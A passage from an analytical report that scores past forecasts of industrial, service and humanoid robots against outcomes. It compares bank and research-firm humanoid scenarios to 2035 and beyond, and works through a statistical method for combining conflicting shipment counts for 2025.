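| 2019 | 2019 | 421,000 | 391,000 | 1.08 |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | 1.06 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 435,000 | 526,000 | 0.83 |
| 2021 | 2024 | 500,000 | 542,000 | 0.92 |
| 2022 | 2022 | 570,000 | 553,000 | 1.03 |
| 2022 | 2023 | 614,000 | 541,000 | 1.13 |
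| 2022 | 2024 | 653,000 | 542,000 | 1.20 |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | 601,000 | 1.15 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 590,000 | 541,000 | 1.09 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 600,000 | 542,000 | 1.11 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | 601,000 | 0.96 |

The outcomes are IFR's latest figures. The one for 2025 comes from IFR's statement that 655,000 installations in 2026 would be a 9% increase.

IFR seems to have made its largest errors by giving too much weight to the most recent years, as many forecasters do. In the 2021 edition, after two flat years, IFR expected a modest recovery. Factories instead installed about a third more robots in 2021 than in 2020, passing 500,000 three years earlier than forecast. A year later IFR expected growth to continue from the new level, and installations stalled. Müller (2022) warned in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2022 Industrial Robots* that the "boom after crisis" would fade, but still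 forecast growth in every year to 2025. By 2025, after two more flat years, IFR's forecast was too low again.

A forecast can also be right by luck. The 2019 edition's forecast for 2022 was only 6% too high. But it assumed average growth of 12% a year from 2020, which implies about 470,000 installations in 2020, and there were 394,000. The effects of the pandemic and the boom that followed roughly cancelled out.

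Comparing IFR's forecasts with two mechanical rules helps show how good the forecasts are. One rule assumes installations will stay at the last published yearly figure, and the other assumes they will change at the average growth rate of the previous four years. In the next table, the average error is the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. The bias is the same average with the signs kept, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

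| | Current year (5 forecasts) | One to three years ahead (7 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| IFR, average error | 8% | 13% |
| IFR, bias | 0% | +11% |
| No change, average error | 11% | 15% |
| No change, bias | −7% | −14% |
| Constant growth, average error | 12% | 24% |
| Constant growth, bias | +2% | +21% |

IFR beat both rules, though it beat the no-change rule only slightly. Its average error for the current year was 8%, which is large for a forecast published in September or October, when the year is about three quarters over. The largest error was 17%, for 2021, and without that year the average falls to 6%.

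Extending past growth gave the least accurate forecasts, mainly because of the 2018 edition. Installations had risen by 114% between 2013 and 2017. The same percentage growth over the next four years would have brought them to about 815,000 in 2021, 55% more than the actual number. IFR forecast somewhat slower growth, and its figure was 20% too high.

For forecasts beyond the current year, the average error was 12% at one year ahead, 20% at two and 12% at three. The differences between horizons mean little, because there is only one two-year forecast and several of the others cover the same years. The upward bias is better supported, since six of the seven longer forecasts were too high.

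In a slow-growing market, a forecast that is moderately too high can be years too early. The 2018 edition forecast that yearly installations would pass 600,000 in 2021. The 2022 edition moved the date to 2023, and the 2023 edition moved it to 2024. Installations actually passed 600,000 in 2025, four years later than the 2018 edition forecast, although its figure for 2021 was only about 20% too high.

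IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. If the error is within the range of errors in its four earlier three-year forecasts, actual installations will be between about 670,000 and 870,000. This range is rough, because four forecasts are too few to establish the worst case and none of them covers a long slump like the one in the 1990s.

### Outcomes that change after publication

Published counts of robots installed in a past year can change several times. IFR first estimated 2021 installations at 486,800. A few months later, it raised the figure to 517,385 in the 2022 edition of its annual report, and then to 526,144 in the 2023 edition, about 8% above the first figure.

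The revision for 2018 was larger. In April 2019 IFR announced a preliminary total of 384,000, a rise of 1%, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *OUTLOOK on World Robotics Report 2019 by IFR* (2019). By September IFR had raised the total to 422,271 and the growth rate to 6%, according to its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019).

| Year | Early figure | Later figure | Change |
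|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 384,000 (preliminary) | 423,321 | +10% |
| 2020 | 384,000 (yearbook) | 394,000 | +3% |
| 2021 | 486,800 (preliminary) | 526,144 | +8% |
| 2022 | 553,052 (yearbook) | 552,946 | 0% |

The two preliminary figures were much too low, and the yearbook figures changed little. Late reports from suppliers can only add robots to the total, so preliminary counts probably tend to be low. Two cases are weak evidence for a fixed correction, but a forecaster who has to start from a preliminary world total should expect it to rise by several per cent.

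Revisions to the counts can also change a forecast's measured error. The 2018 edition's forecast for 2021 was 29% too high against the preliminary count but 20% too high against the latest one. The 2021 edition's forecast for that year was too low, and the revisions increased its error from 11% to 17%.

The final figures are also uncertain, as two counts for 2024 show. Robotics 24/7's *Global industrial robot shipments declined in 2024, recovery expected in 2025* (2025) reported that Interact Analysis counted just over 505,000 shipments. IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gives 542,076 installations, 7% more. A forecast that matched one count exactly could therefore miss the other by almost as much as IFR's current-year forecasts miss its own count on average.

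### Service and household robots

Forecasts for service robots have a more uneven record, partly because the machines that sold well were often different from the ones forecasters expected. In 2001 the Japan Robot Association predicted that the Japanese robot market would reach 3 trillion yen in 2010, with much of the growth coming from robots for homes, medicine and care. Sales in 2010 were well below 1 trillion yen, and most were still of industrial robots. The forecast was more than three times actual sales, an error similar to those in the American forecasts for 1990.

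The United Nations did better with household robots. In 2004 it estimated that people owned about 607,000 of them, mainly vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and expected roughly 4.1 million by the end of 2007. By May 2006 the American company iRobot alone had sold two million Roomba vacuum cleaners, so the forecast was at least in the right range. The UN's statisticians had an advantage over their Japanese counterparts because they were forecasting sales of a product that was already selling quickly in shops for a few hundred dollars.

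Fast early sales don't guarantee success, as SoftBank's Pepper showed. SoftBank began selling Pepper, a humanoid on a wheeled base, to Japanese households in 2015. The company planned to sell 1,000 a month, and the first 1,000 sold out within a minute. At 1,000 a month, it would have sold 60,000 in five years. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had made only about 27,000 and had stopped production the year before.

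The Pepper plan was more than twice the actual number, and the shortfall wasn't visible in the first months of sales. SoftBank offered only 1,000 robots a month, so early sales couldn't show how many people would still want one after the enthusiasts had bought theirs, or how many businesses would keep a robot that mostly greeted visitors.

Warehouse robots, by contrast, spread quickly. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of low wheeled robots that carry shelves, for $775 million in 2012. In mid-2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. Amazon's warehouses worldwide have more than twice as many robots as there are industrial robots in all American factories.

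The American forecasts from the 1980s covered only fixed arms, so they could not have predicted the growth in consumer robots. Hunt and Hunt described robots as "essentially" stationary machines with a manipulator arm. They also saw no early prospect of a large home market, which was right for 1990. By 2025, however, suppliers were selling more than 34 million consumer robots a year, so most robots were of kinds the forecasts had left out.

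### Early humanoid forecasts

Humanoid forecasts have a short record, and only those for 2025 and 2026 can be checked yet, and only provisionally. The Chinese research firm GGII expected about 12,400 sales worldwide in 2025. In April 2025, Bank of America expected 18,000 shipments that year. Until January 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast 14,000 sales in China for 2026. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, said in December 2025 that world shipments would exceed 50,000 in 2026.

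| Forecaster | Year and market | Forecast | Outcome so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGII | 2025, world | 12,400 | 13,000–18,000 | 0.7–0.95 |
| Bank of America | 2025, world | 18,000 | 13,000–18,000 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2026, China | 14,000 | over 19,000 by June | below 0.74 |
| TrendForce | 2026, world | over 50,000 | over 38,000 by September | probably close to 1 |

For 2025, a forecast's measured accuracy depends more on which tracker's count is used than on who made the forecast. Bank of America's forecast matched IDC's count exactly but was 38% above Omdia's. GGII's was 31% below IDC's count and almost matched Omdia's. Both forecasts, made no more than a year ahead, were far above IFR's total of 7,000 full-size humanoids.

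Morgan Stanley's forecast for China proved too low within six months, although the bank's narrower definition may account for part of the gap. The bank doubled the forecast to 28,000 in January and later doubled it again, which suggests that its original method estimated the growth rate poorly.

TrendForce's forecast for 2026 may turn out almost right because two differences from the trackers' figures nearly cancel out. It described 50,000 shipments as growth of more than 700%, which implies only about 6,000 in 2025, less than half of the lowest tracker's count. But that growth rate is well above the roughly threefold growth the trackers now expect. Judging the method by its 2026 result would therefore lead to too much confidence in its 2028 forecast.

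Longer-range forecasts have become outdated sooner. In early 2025, Interact Analysis expected shipments of just over 40,000 humanoids in 2032, a number that makers will almost certainly pass in 2026. Company targets, by contrast, have tended to be too high. Tesla hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, but the trackers' estimates for that year range from about 130 to almost 800.

Judging these forecasts by shipments can also make them look better or worse than judging them by useful work would. Few of the humanoids sold so far went to factories, so an analyst who expected low sales because the robots weren't ready for factory work may have underestimated sales but been right that the robots weren't ready.

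### Which way the errors lean

Robot forecasts that looked several years ahead have more often been too high than too low. All six American forecasts for 1990 were too high, as were the Japanese forecast for 2010, the UN's for 2003 and six of IFR's seven longer-term forecasts. Analysts' recent forecasts for humanoids have tended to be too low, but they cover only the first two years of rapid growth. In 1981, American robot sales had also just risen by about 45% in a year, but they were flat the following year.

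The American forecasts all failed because of the same weak decade, and IFR's forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all failed because of the same pause in growth. Counting these as a dozen independent failures would exaggerate how consistently forecasters are too optimistic.

The best-known failures are more extreme than the typical one. Hunt and Hunt quote an estimate, from an early-1980s *Newsweek* article, that 800,000 people would work in robot production by 1990. The U.S. Commerce Department found 1,345 employees at the surviving American robot companies in 1989, so the estimate was almost 600 times too high. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, which would have meant about 40 technicians for every robot. Specialists who had to publish a forecast of the number of robots were wrong by a factor of two to four. Someone who remembers only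 the magazine stories would give too little weight to a careful forecast.

Unexpected successes distort the record in the opposite direction, because critics can look up a failed forecast decades later but have no forecast to score when a product succeeds without anyone predicting it. Amazon's million robots don't appear in any table of forecasts that were too low, because the forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s had no category for shelf-carrying robots. A record of only published forecasts therefore makes forecasters look more optimistic about robots as a whole than they were.

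Hunt and Hunt listed only public forecasts that people in the industry often quoted and respected. They hadn't seen the originals of the private studies that market research firms sold, so they left those out, but they noted that these studies tended to be optimistic and projected 100,000 robots or more by 1990. Including them would probably have increased the average error.

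## Expert forecasts and investment-bank scenarios for humanoids

Banks and research firms publish humanoid forecasts that run to 2035, 2050 or 2060. Two or three years of sales data is too little to extrapolate that far, so analysts usually start from the number of jobs robots might do. They then estimate how many of those jobs employers would give to robots, and how much prices and factory capacity would limit adoption.

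### How Morgan Stanley reaches a billion

The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

robots at work = jobs × share that robots could do × share of those that employers automate × robots per job

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts more than one billion humanoids in use by 2050, with about 930 million at work and 80 million in homes. The bank began with the United States, where it examined 831 job classifications and forecast 40,000 humanoids by 2030, 8 million by 2040 and 63 million by 2050. According to the bank's *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?*, the 63 million robots could affect 40% of employees and about $3 trillion in pay.

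The bank seems to assume one robot per job. The United States has about 160 million employees, and 40% of that is 64 million, close to the forecast of 63 million robots. Dividing $3 trillion by 63 million gives about $47,600 per robot, close to one worker's yearly pay. The same 40% fits China, which has a workforce of about 734 million and a forecast of 302 million humanoids, about 298 million of them at work.

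The forecast total depends heavily on the assumed number of robots per job, so a higher forecast can mean that the robots are less productive. If each robot worked two shifts at human speed, it would do two jobs, and the American total would fall to about 32 million. If each worked one shift at half speed, the same jobs would need about 128 million robots, though fewer employers would want them.

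In 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its 2050 forecast for humanoids in the United States from 63 million to 77.7 million. About 15 million of the new total are in homes, which leaves 62.7 million at work, so the increase seems to come entirely from adding households. The bank's household figures for China look inconsistent. It expects 3% of households to own a humanoid, which would be about 15 million of China's nearly 500 million households, but it puts the household total at 4 million.

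Price determines which jobs are worth automating. Morgan Stanley put the cost of a humanoid in rich countries at $200,000 in 2024 and expects it to fall to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050. At $47,600 in saved pay a year, a robot that fully replaced one worker would pay for itself in about three years at the 2028 price and one year at the 2050 price, before repairs, electricity and supervision. Goldman Sachs's *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024) assumes more generously in its payback analysis that a robot would be twice as efficient as a person. A robot half as efficient as a person would take four times as long to pay for itself as the one Goldman Sachs assumed.

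Morgan Stanley expects adoption to be slow until the mid-2030s. Investing.com's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) reports the bank's forecast of 13 million humanoids in use in 2035. Reaching a billion by 2050 would then require growth of about 34% a year for 15 years. At 25% the total would be about 370 million, and at 45% about 3.4 billion. Although the number of robots would be small in the early years, percentage growth would be fast. Makers had sold nearly 60,000 humanoids by September 2026, and reaching 13 million by the end of 2035 would take growth of about 80% a year.

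News articles can also misreport long-range forecasts. The Christian Post's *Over 1 billion humanoid robots could be in use by 2035* presented the bank's figures for 2050, including the 80 million robots in homes, as figures for 2035.

### Shipments in 2030 and 2035

The forecasts are easier to compare as yearly shipments. The Goldman Sachs figures come from 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, and the Bank of America figures come from Fortune (2026). Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) gives the lowest forecast for 2035. Morgan Stanley's figures cover only China and come from China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026).

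| Forecaster | Edition | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | previous | 51,000 | 256,000 | 1.4 million |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 75,000 | 890,000 | 6.5 million |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 90,000 | 1.2 million | |
| IDC | April 2026 | | over 510,000 | |
| IDC | September 2026 | | over 750,000 | |
| Omdia | latest | | | about 2.6 million |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | under 100,000 | | over 700,000 |
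| Morgan Stanley (China) | June 2026 | 50,000 | 446,000 | |

For 2035, Goldman Sachs expects about nine times as many humanoids as Interact Analysis. Both forecasts imply an average price of about $21,000 per robot, so they must disagree about how many customers will want one at that price. Interact Analysis expects the commercial turning point in 2032, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). The firm attributes today's demand to small trials, subsidies and partnerships. Its forecast has still risen greatly since early 2025, when it expected just over 40,000 shipments in 2032.

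Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast for the humanoid market twice. The bank says its first edition put the market at $6 billion or more in 10 to 15 years. In January 2024 Du and Isayama raised the 2035 figure to $38 billion, and the bank now expects $138 billion. The latest revision also multiplied the forecast for 2035 shipments by 4.6. This increase is the product of three factors: about 1.5 from a higher starting point in 2026, 2.4 from faster growth between 2026 and 2030, and 1.3 from faster growth between 2030 and 2035.

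For the new forecast to be right, humanoids would also have to work in more kinds of jobs. Du and Isayama tested their 2024 forecast by assuming that humanoids replaced 5% to 15% of workers in car manufacturing and several dangerous occupations, which gave demand for 1.1 to 3.5 million robots. That implies about 22 million jobs in those occupations. If humanoids last five years, as Du and Isayama assumed, the new shipment forecast would put about 17 million in use in 2035, equal to three quarters of the number of those jobs. The bank's analysts now expect warehouses to adopt humanoids first and car factories second.

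Morgan Stanley has more than tripled its 2026 forecast for China, but Humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley identifies humanoid robot supply chain leaders* reports that the bank's 2026 research still expected just over a billion humanoids by 2050 and slow adoption until at least 2035. The 2050 forecast starts from the size of the workforce, so current sales have little influence on it.

According to *Physical AI, part 2* (Huskey and Cook, 2026), Bank of America expects three billion humanoids by 2060, 62% of them in households. That leaves about 1.1 billion outside the home, close to the 930 million Morgan Stanley expects there by 2050. Most of the difference between the two forecasts is in household robots, of which Bank of America expects almost 1.9 billion and Morgan Stanley 80 million.

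Some firms forecast only revenue. Quinn, in *“Physical AI” Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035*, reports that Barclays expects $40 billion to $200 billion in 2035. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, forecasts up to $750 billion. At $21,000 per robot, these amounts would buy about 1.9 million, 9.4 million and 35 million humanoids. The number of robots would be lower if the revenue includes software and services.

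Many of these forecasters have business interests in the outcome. Goldman Sachs warns readers that it seeks business from companies its analysts cover, and research firms sell reports on the market. Rodney Brooks, the best-known sceptic, co-founded a company that makes non-humanoid warehouse robots. These interests are a reason to check the forecasts' assumptions, but they don't show that any forecast is wrong.

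### The case for fast spread

People who expect humanoids to spread quickly think the limits of AI were the main obstacle and that this obstacle is disappearing. Du and Isayama wrote that AI progress had surprised them most. Engineers used to program a robot's movements rule by rule, whereas newer systems learn to turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into movement. A robot that can learn many jobs this way has a far larger market than one that needs new programming for each one.

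Costs have also fallen faster than expected. Goldman Sachs had assumed a decline of 15% to 20% a year, but in 2023 the cost of making a humanoid fell by about 40%, mainly because cheaper components became available. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for one robot to fall from about $35,000 to below $17,000.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production would then cut the cost of a robot from $100,000 to about $11,000. If costs instead fell by 7% per doubling, as Unitree's accounts suggest for 2025, the same increase would cut the cost only to about $48,000.

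*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) is the most detailed study of production. It considers a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when makers are building about 200,000 humanoids a year, and demand becomes almost unlimited. In the most comparable cases from past emergencies, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, yearly production growth rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier rate. A similar increase in growth for humanoids would bring production to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

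They then checked whether factories and parts suppliers could keep up. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. 龙 reports that Tesla is already converting its Model S and Model X lines in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid. Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

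The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. Factories worldwide make about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A fairly simple humanoid uses six, so that is enough for 500,000 robots a year if no one else buys any. Robots with complex hands might need three times as many reducers of all kinds. Denain and Rivière expect Chinese suppliers to expand quickly because they accept low margins and work close to the robot makers.

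Allowing for these limits, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Even the lowest figure is above every 2030 forecast in the table, so supply alone wouldn't prevent the banks' forecasts from coming true. The main question is whether customers will want that many robots.

Robots that help build factories and other robots could speed up production further. Denain and Rivière leave this out of their estimates because it would matter only after makers had deployed many capable robots. In *The industrial explosion*, Forethought expects AI systems to direct human workers first. One commenter on the LessWrong forum, discussing *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligent AI. That would be roughly 60,000 times the 2025 level,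 and no historical case in Denain and Rivière's study comes close to that increase.

### The case for slow spread

Sceptics think that robots' physical abilities will improve much more slowly than AI software. In March 2025 Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which covers the period to 1 January 2036. He predicted that robots in actual use would remain far less dexterous than human hands throughout that period, and that walking humanoids would remain too dangerous for people to be near unless engineers developed new kinds of mechanical systems.

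Brooks has argued that even billions of dollars won't make today's humanoids dexterous. Companies train them largely on video, which contains no information about touch, and people rely on touch for most work with their hands. Two-legged robots are also harder to certify for work beside people, because they fall over when the power is cut, while most factory robots stop safely.

Brooks scores his own predictions every January, and his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) includes a section on what he nearly got wrong. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the long tables of dated predictions he had kept since 2018, partly because few dates remained. He will keep scoring five newer predictions, which he calls "directional". These will be harder to score because they include no measure of dexterity or safety. They also do not cover sales, so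 makers could ship millions of clumsy or wheeled humanoids by 2036 without proving him wrong.

Robots that work can still spread slowly. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant describes a robotics company whose product worked six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. The speaker suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin profit margins held it back. Customers also have to fit robots into their existing operations. In the 1980s, doing so often cost more than the robot itself.

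Weak demand is the most immediate concern. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Chinese makers were struggling to find enough buyers for mass production. Morgan Stanley estimated Chinese humanoid orders at more than 2 billion yuan in 2025, many of them from state-owned companies that wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. The Wire China's *China says 100,000 humanoid robots will march off production lines this year* (2026) also describes finding customers as harder than building the robots.

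Investment has been a poor guide to demand. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* concludes that its earlier forecast was right about the product but wrong about investment. Investors put about $3 billion into humanoid companies in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. The review cites contract renewals, hours of use and how often people have to intervene as better evidence.

### What forecasting platforms expect

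On Metaculus, volunteers estimate probabilities or quantities and the site combines their answers. Its robot questions have attracted few forecasters. The table draws on two Metaculus questions, *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* and *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), and a newer set listed in *Questions by exmateriae*. The ranges cover the middle half of forecasts.

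| Question | Date | Forecasters | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla make 1,000 identical humanoids before 2028? | June 2025 | 151 | 10% (5–30%) |
| How many humanoids will makers sell for domestic tasks before 2031? | November 2024 | 17 | 4.7 million (1.6–11.3 million) |
| Same question | October 2025 | 23 | 3.5 million |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031? | December 2026 | 31 | 80% |
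| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers supply by the end of 2030? | December 2026 | 11 | 67% |

The estimate for domestic humanoids looks too high. If shipments grow steadily between Goldman Sachs's figures for 2026 and 2030, makers will have sold about 1.9 million humanoids for all purposes by the end of 2030. The forecasters expected nearly twice as many for homes alone. With only 23 participants, a few optimists could have raised the estimate.

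Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, were too cautious about a nearer milestone. In December 2025, *Will 10K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* stood at 88%, although the trackers' counts for 2025 alone would soon exceed 10,000. Some of the doubt may have come from the rules, which count only robots that are at least 1.25 metres tall and can lift a 5 kg box and carry it 10 metres. Many of the robots in the trackers' totals might not meet these requirements. In *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, which had the same rules and stood at 79%, one trader expected production to stay below 2,500 a year until the end of the decade, but AgiBot and Unitree each passed that figure in 2025.

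Goldman Sachs has also surveyed company executives, and about 40% expected general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years. The answers can't easily be converted into a number of robots, because a workflow may involve one worker or hundreds.

### When a press release settles the question

The Tesla question resolves as Yes if "credible reports" indicate that the company has made 1,000 humanoids of the same model. The robots must walk, carry objects and work without direct human control. Tesla is the main source of information on all these points, and two forecasters disagreed mostly about how far to trust it. In 2024 one gave a probability of 99.9%, citing Elon Musk's remark to investors that Tesla aimed to have a thousand or more robots at work in 2025. The other gave 1%, citing Tesla's history of delays.

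Suppose there is a 30% chance that Tesla will build 1,000 robots that meet the rules, and that it will certainly announce them if it does. If it doesn't, suppose there is a 20% chance that it will announce 1,000 anyway, perhaps by combining several versions or including remote-controlled robots, and that reporters will repeat the number. The chance of a Yes is then 30% + 70% × 20% = 44%. A forecaster who answers 44% will on average score better than one who answers 30%, even if both know the same about Tesla's factory, because the score depends on the announcement.

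The estimate for Tesla later rose to 33%, gaining 15 points in one week, although the number of forecasters had barely changed. The percentage doesn't show whether the forecasters had learned about production or were expecting an announcement. The trackers' figures don't show this either, because their estimates for Tesla in 2025 differ about sixfold. By the highest estimate, Tesla would need only about 200 more robots if they were all the same model.

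Vague resolution criteria can also raise a forecast. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The reasons listed for a Yes included the question's unclear resolution criteria.

Another Manifold question, *Which Humanoid Robot will first go into production?*, has stricter rules. It requires 1,000 robots delivered to at least ten customers and excludes pre-orders. But it named only American companies as candidates, and traders at one point gave all other makers combined a 27% chance. If a question also required audited sales figures, like those in Unitree's prospectus, a misleading announcement would be less likely to affect how it resolved.

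### Whether robot forecasts are too low, like AI forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Forecasts for 2025 had been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But on a cybersecurity test, forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

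Early forecasts of humanoid sales were often too low as well, including Morgan Stanley's for China and Interact Analysis's for 2032. But some analysts may now have overcorrected. Goldman Sachs's old forecast of 51,000 shipments in 2026 is close to the 50,000 Counterpoint expects. Goldman's new forecast of 75,000 would require about 37,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, more than twice as many as Counterpoint counted in the third. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 would require about 52,000.

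Forecasts of when humanoids would become useful have tended to be too early. In January 2024, Du and Isayama expected factory use to become economically viable between 2024 and 2027, but most humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 still went to research, data collection and entertainment. Musk has postponed public sales of Optimus to the end of 2027, according to China Money Network. Todd's finding therefore seems to apply to early humanoid sales but not to useful work.

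Manufacturing and installation are one reason for the difference. Millions of people can use a better AI model on the day its developer releases it, but manufacturers have to build each robot and customers have to fit it into a workplace. The number of robots in use grows by 34% a year in Morgan Stanley's scenario, so if better AI brought that scenario forward by two years, about 1.8 times as many robots would be in use at any given date. Better AI would have a much larger effect if it also raised the growth rate, as in Denain and Rivière's scenario, but that would require robots good enough for employers to want millions of them.

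## Combining conflicting figures into one forecast

Trackers, robot makers and banks give forecasters conflicting numbers, and a plain average would combine figures that measure different things. The procedure below keeps those figures separate for as long as possible.

1. Define the quantity: which robots, at which stage, where and when.
2. Convert every figure to that quantity, and set aside any that won't convert.
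3. Trace each figure to whoever first produced it, and count repeats once.
4. Give each source a bias and a random error.
5. Estimate the true count, with a range.
6. Project it forward with uncertain growth.
7. Widen the range to allow for how wrong past forecasts have been.

### From many articles to a few counts

The worked example is the number of humanoids of any height, on legs or wheels, that makers shipped worldwide in 2025. The choice of definition affects the growth rate as well as the count. IDC expects shipments of wheeled humanoids to grow about 120% a year to 2030, and shipments of full-size two-legged ones to grow a little over 95% a year.

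Some figures can't be converted to a common definition. IFR's 7,000 covers only full-size humanoids, so a forecaster would need to know what share of all humanoids are full-size. According to CGTN, full-size models brought in 41.6% of the $440 million in revenue that IDC estimated for 2025, or about $183 million. If IDC had also counted 7,000 of them, their average price would have been $26,000, barely more than the $23,000 average for smaller ones. IDC says full-size models sell for more, so it probably counted well under 7,000, and no simple ratio connects its total to IFR's. The Chinese industry committee's figure of 40,000 for the first half of 2026 has no published definition.

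Tracing the remaining figures to their sources further reduces the number of separate counts. CGTN and Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* both reported IDC's count. In December 2026, Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* and HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* both reported Counterpoint's. These four articles therefore provide two counts. AgiBot's statement that it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 isn't a separate count either, because the company was quoting Counterpoint.

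The three remaining counts for 2025 are about 13,300 from Omdia, 16,000 from Counterpoint and 18,000 from IDC. The Omdia figure comes from dividing AgiBot's 5,168 robots by the 39% share that TechNode gives. News reports round Omdia's total to 13,000.

### Separating bias from error

A simple model connects each published count to the true one:

log(reported) = log(true) + source bias + error

A source's bias is the part of its mistake that stays the same from one count to the next, and its error is the random part. Natural logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so a source that is always 20% too high has a bias of 0.18 whether the market is 1,000 robots or a million.

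The reports alone can show how much the sources differ from each other, but not how far they all are from the truth. Suppose three trackers report counts that average 15,650. The true number could be 15,650, with biases that cancel out, or 12,000, with the average source 30% too high. The reports fit both possibilities equally well, and a fourth or fifth tracker wouldn't help distinguish them.

Establishing the level requires an outside check that measures the same thing as the trackers, such as an audited sales figure, a customs count or a census of customers. Customs data don't yet qualify because they count humanoids together with robot dogs. Unitree alone sold 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, almost six for every humanoid it sold, according to a Xinhua news agency report on its prospectus. No one has published a customer census of humanoids.

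Unitree's own count of more than 5,500 deliveries, which its audited accounts roughly confirm, is the best check available for 2025. Measured against it, Omdia's bias for Unitree is about −0.27 and Counterpoint's is about −0.25. The safer way to correct their world totals is to add only the missing Unitree robots. Raising the totals by the same proportion would be wrong, because the trackers had more reason to miss Unitree's robots than AgiBot's. AgiBot had already announced a production figure they could use, while Unitree had published nothing.

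| Tracker | Published total for 2025 | Its figure for Unitree | Total with 5,500 for Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 13,300 | 4,200 | 14,600 |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 4,300 | 17,200 |
| IDC | 18,000 | below 5,200 | at least 18,300 |

### How many humanoids makers shipped in 2025

The geometric mean is the natural average for counts that differ by ratios. It is the number whose logarithm is the average of the counts' logarithms. The logarithms of the three published totals are 9.496, 9.680 and 9.798, and their average is 9.658, which corresponds to about 15,650 robots.

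The range around that number depends on whether the trackers' errors are independent. The three logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.153. If the errors are independent, 0.153 is also the typical error of one tracker, and the error of the average is 0.153 divided by the square root of three.

If the errors are correlated, the three trackers share part of their error. The shared part moves every count in the same direction, so it doesn't show up in the gaps between them. With a correlation of ρ, the typical error of one tracker is the observed spread divided by √(1 − ρ), and the error of the average is the typical error multiplied by √((1 + 2ρ)/3).

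| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed spread of the logarithms | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Typical error of one tracker | 0.153 | 0.341 |
| Error of the average | 0.088 | 0.318 |
| Multiply or divide by (95% range) | 1.19 | 1.86 |
| 95% range | 13,200–18,600 | 8,400–29,000 |

At a correlation of 0.8, three trackers contain about as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and a hundred would contain no more than 1.25 independent ones.

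The 0.8 is an assumption, since it can't be estimated from the counts. But Omdia and Counterpoint made nearly identical mistakes about Unitree, which is a good reason to assume a high value.

Both ranges are also too narrow, because the spread is estimated from only three points. The usual correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 4.30, which widens the independent range to 10,700 to 22,900 and the correlated range to 4,000 to 61,000. A forecaster would learn almost nothing new from a range that wide.

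The makers' own figures narrow the range further. Unitree's 5,500 humanoids, AgiBot's roughly 5,100 and the 1,079 full-size ones in UBTECH's accounts add up to about 11,700. The true total can be lower only if one of these companies' figures is badly wrong. Dozens of small makers publish no figures, so there is no similar evidence to limit the upper end.

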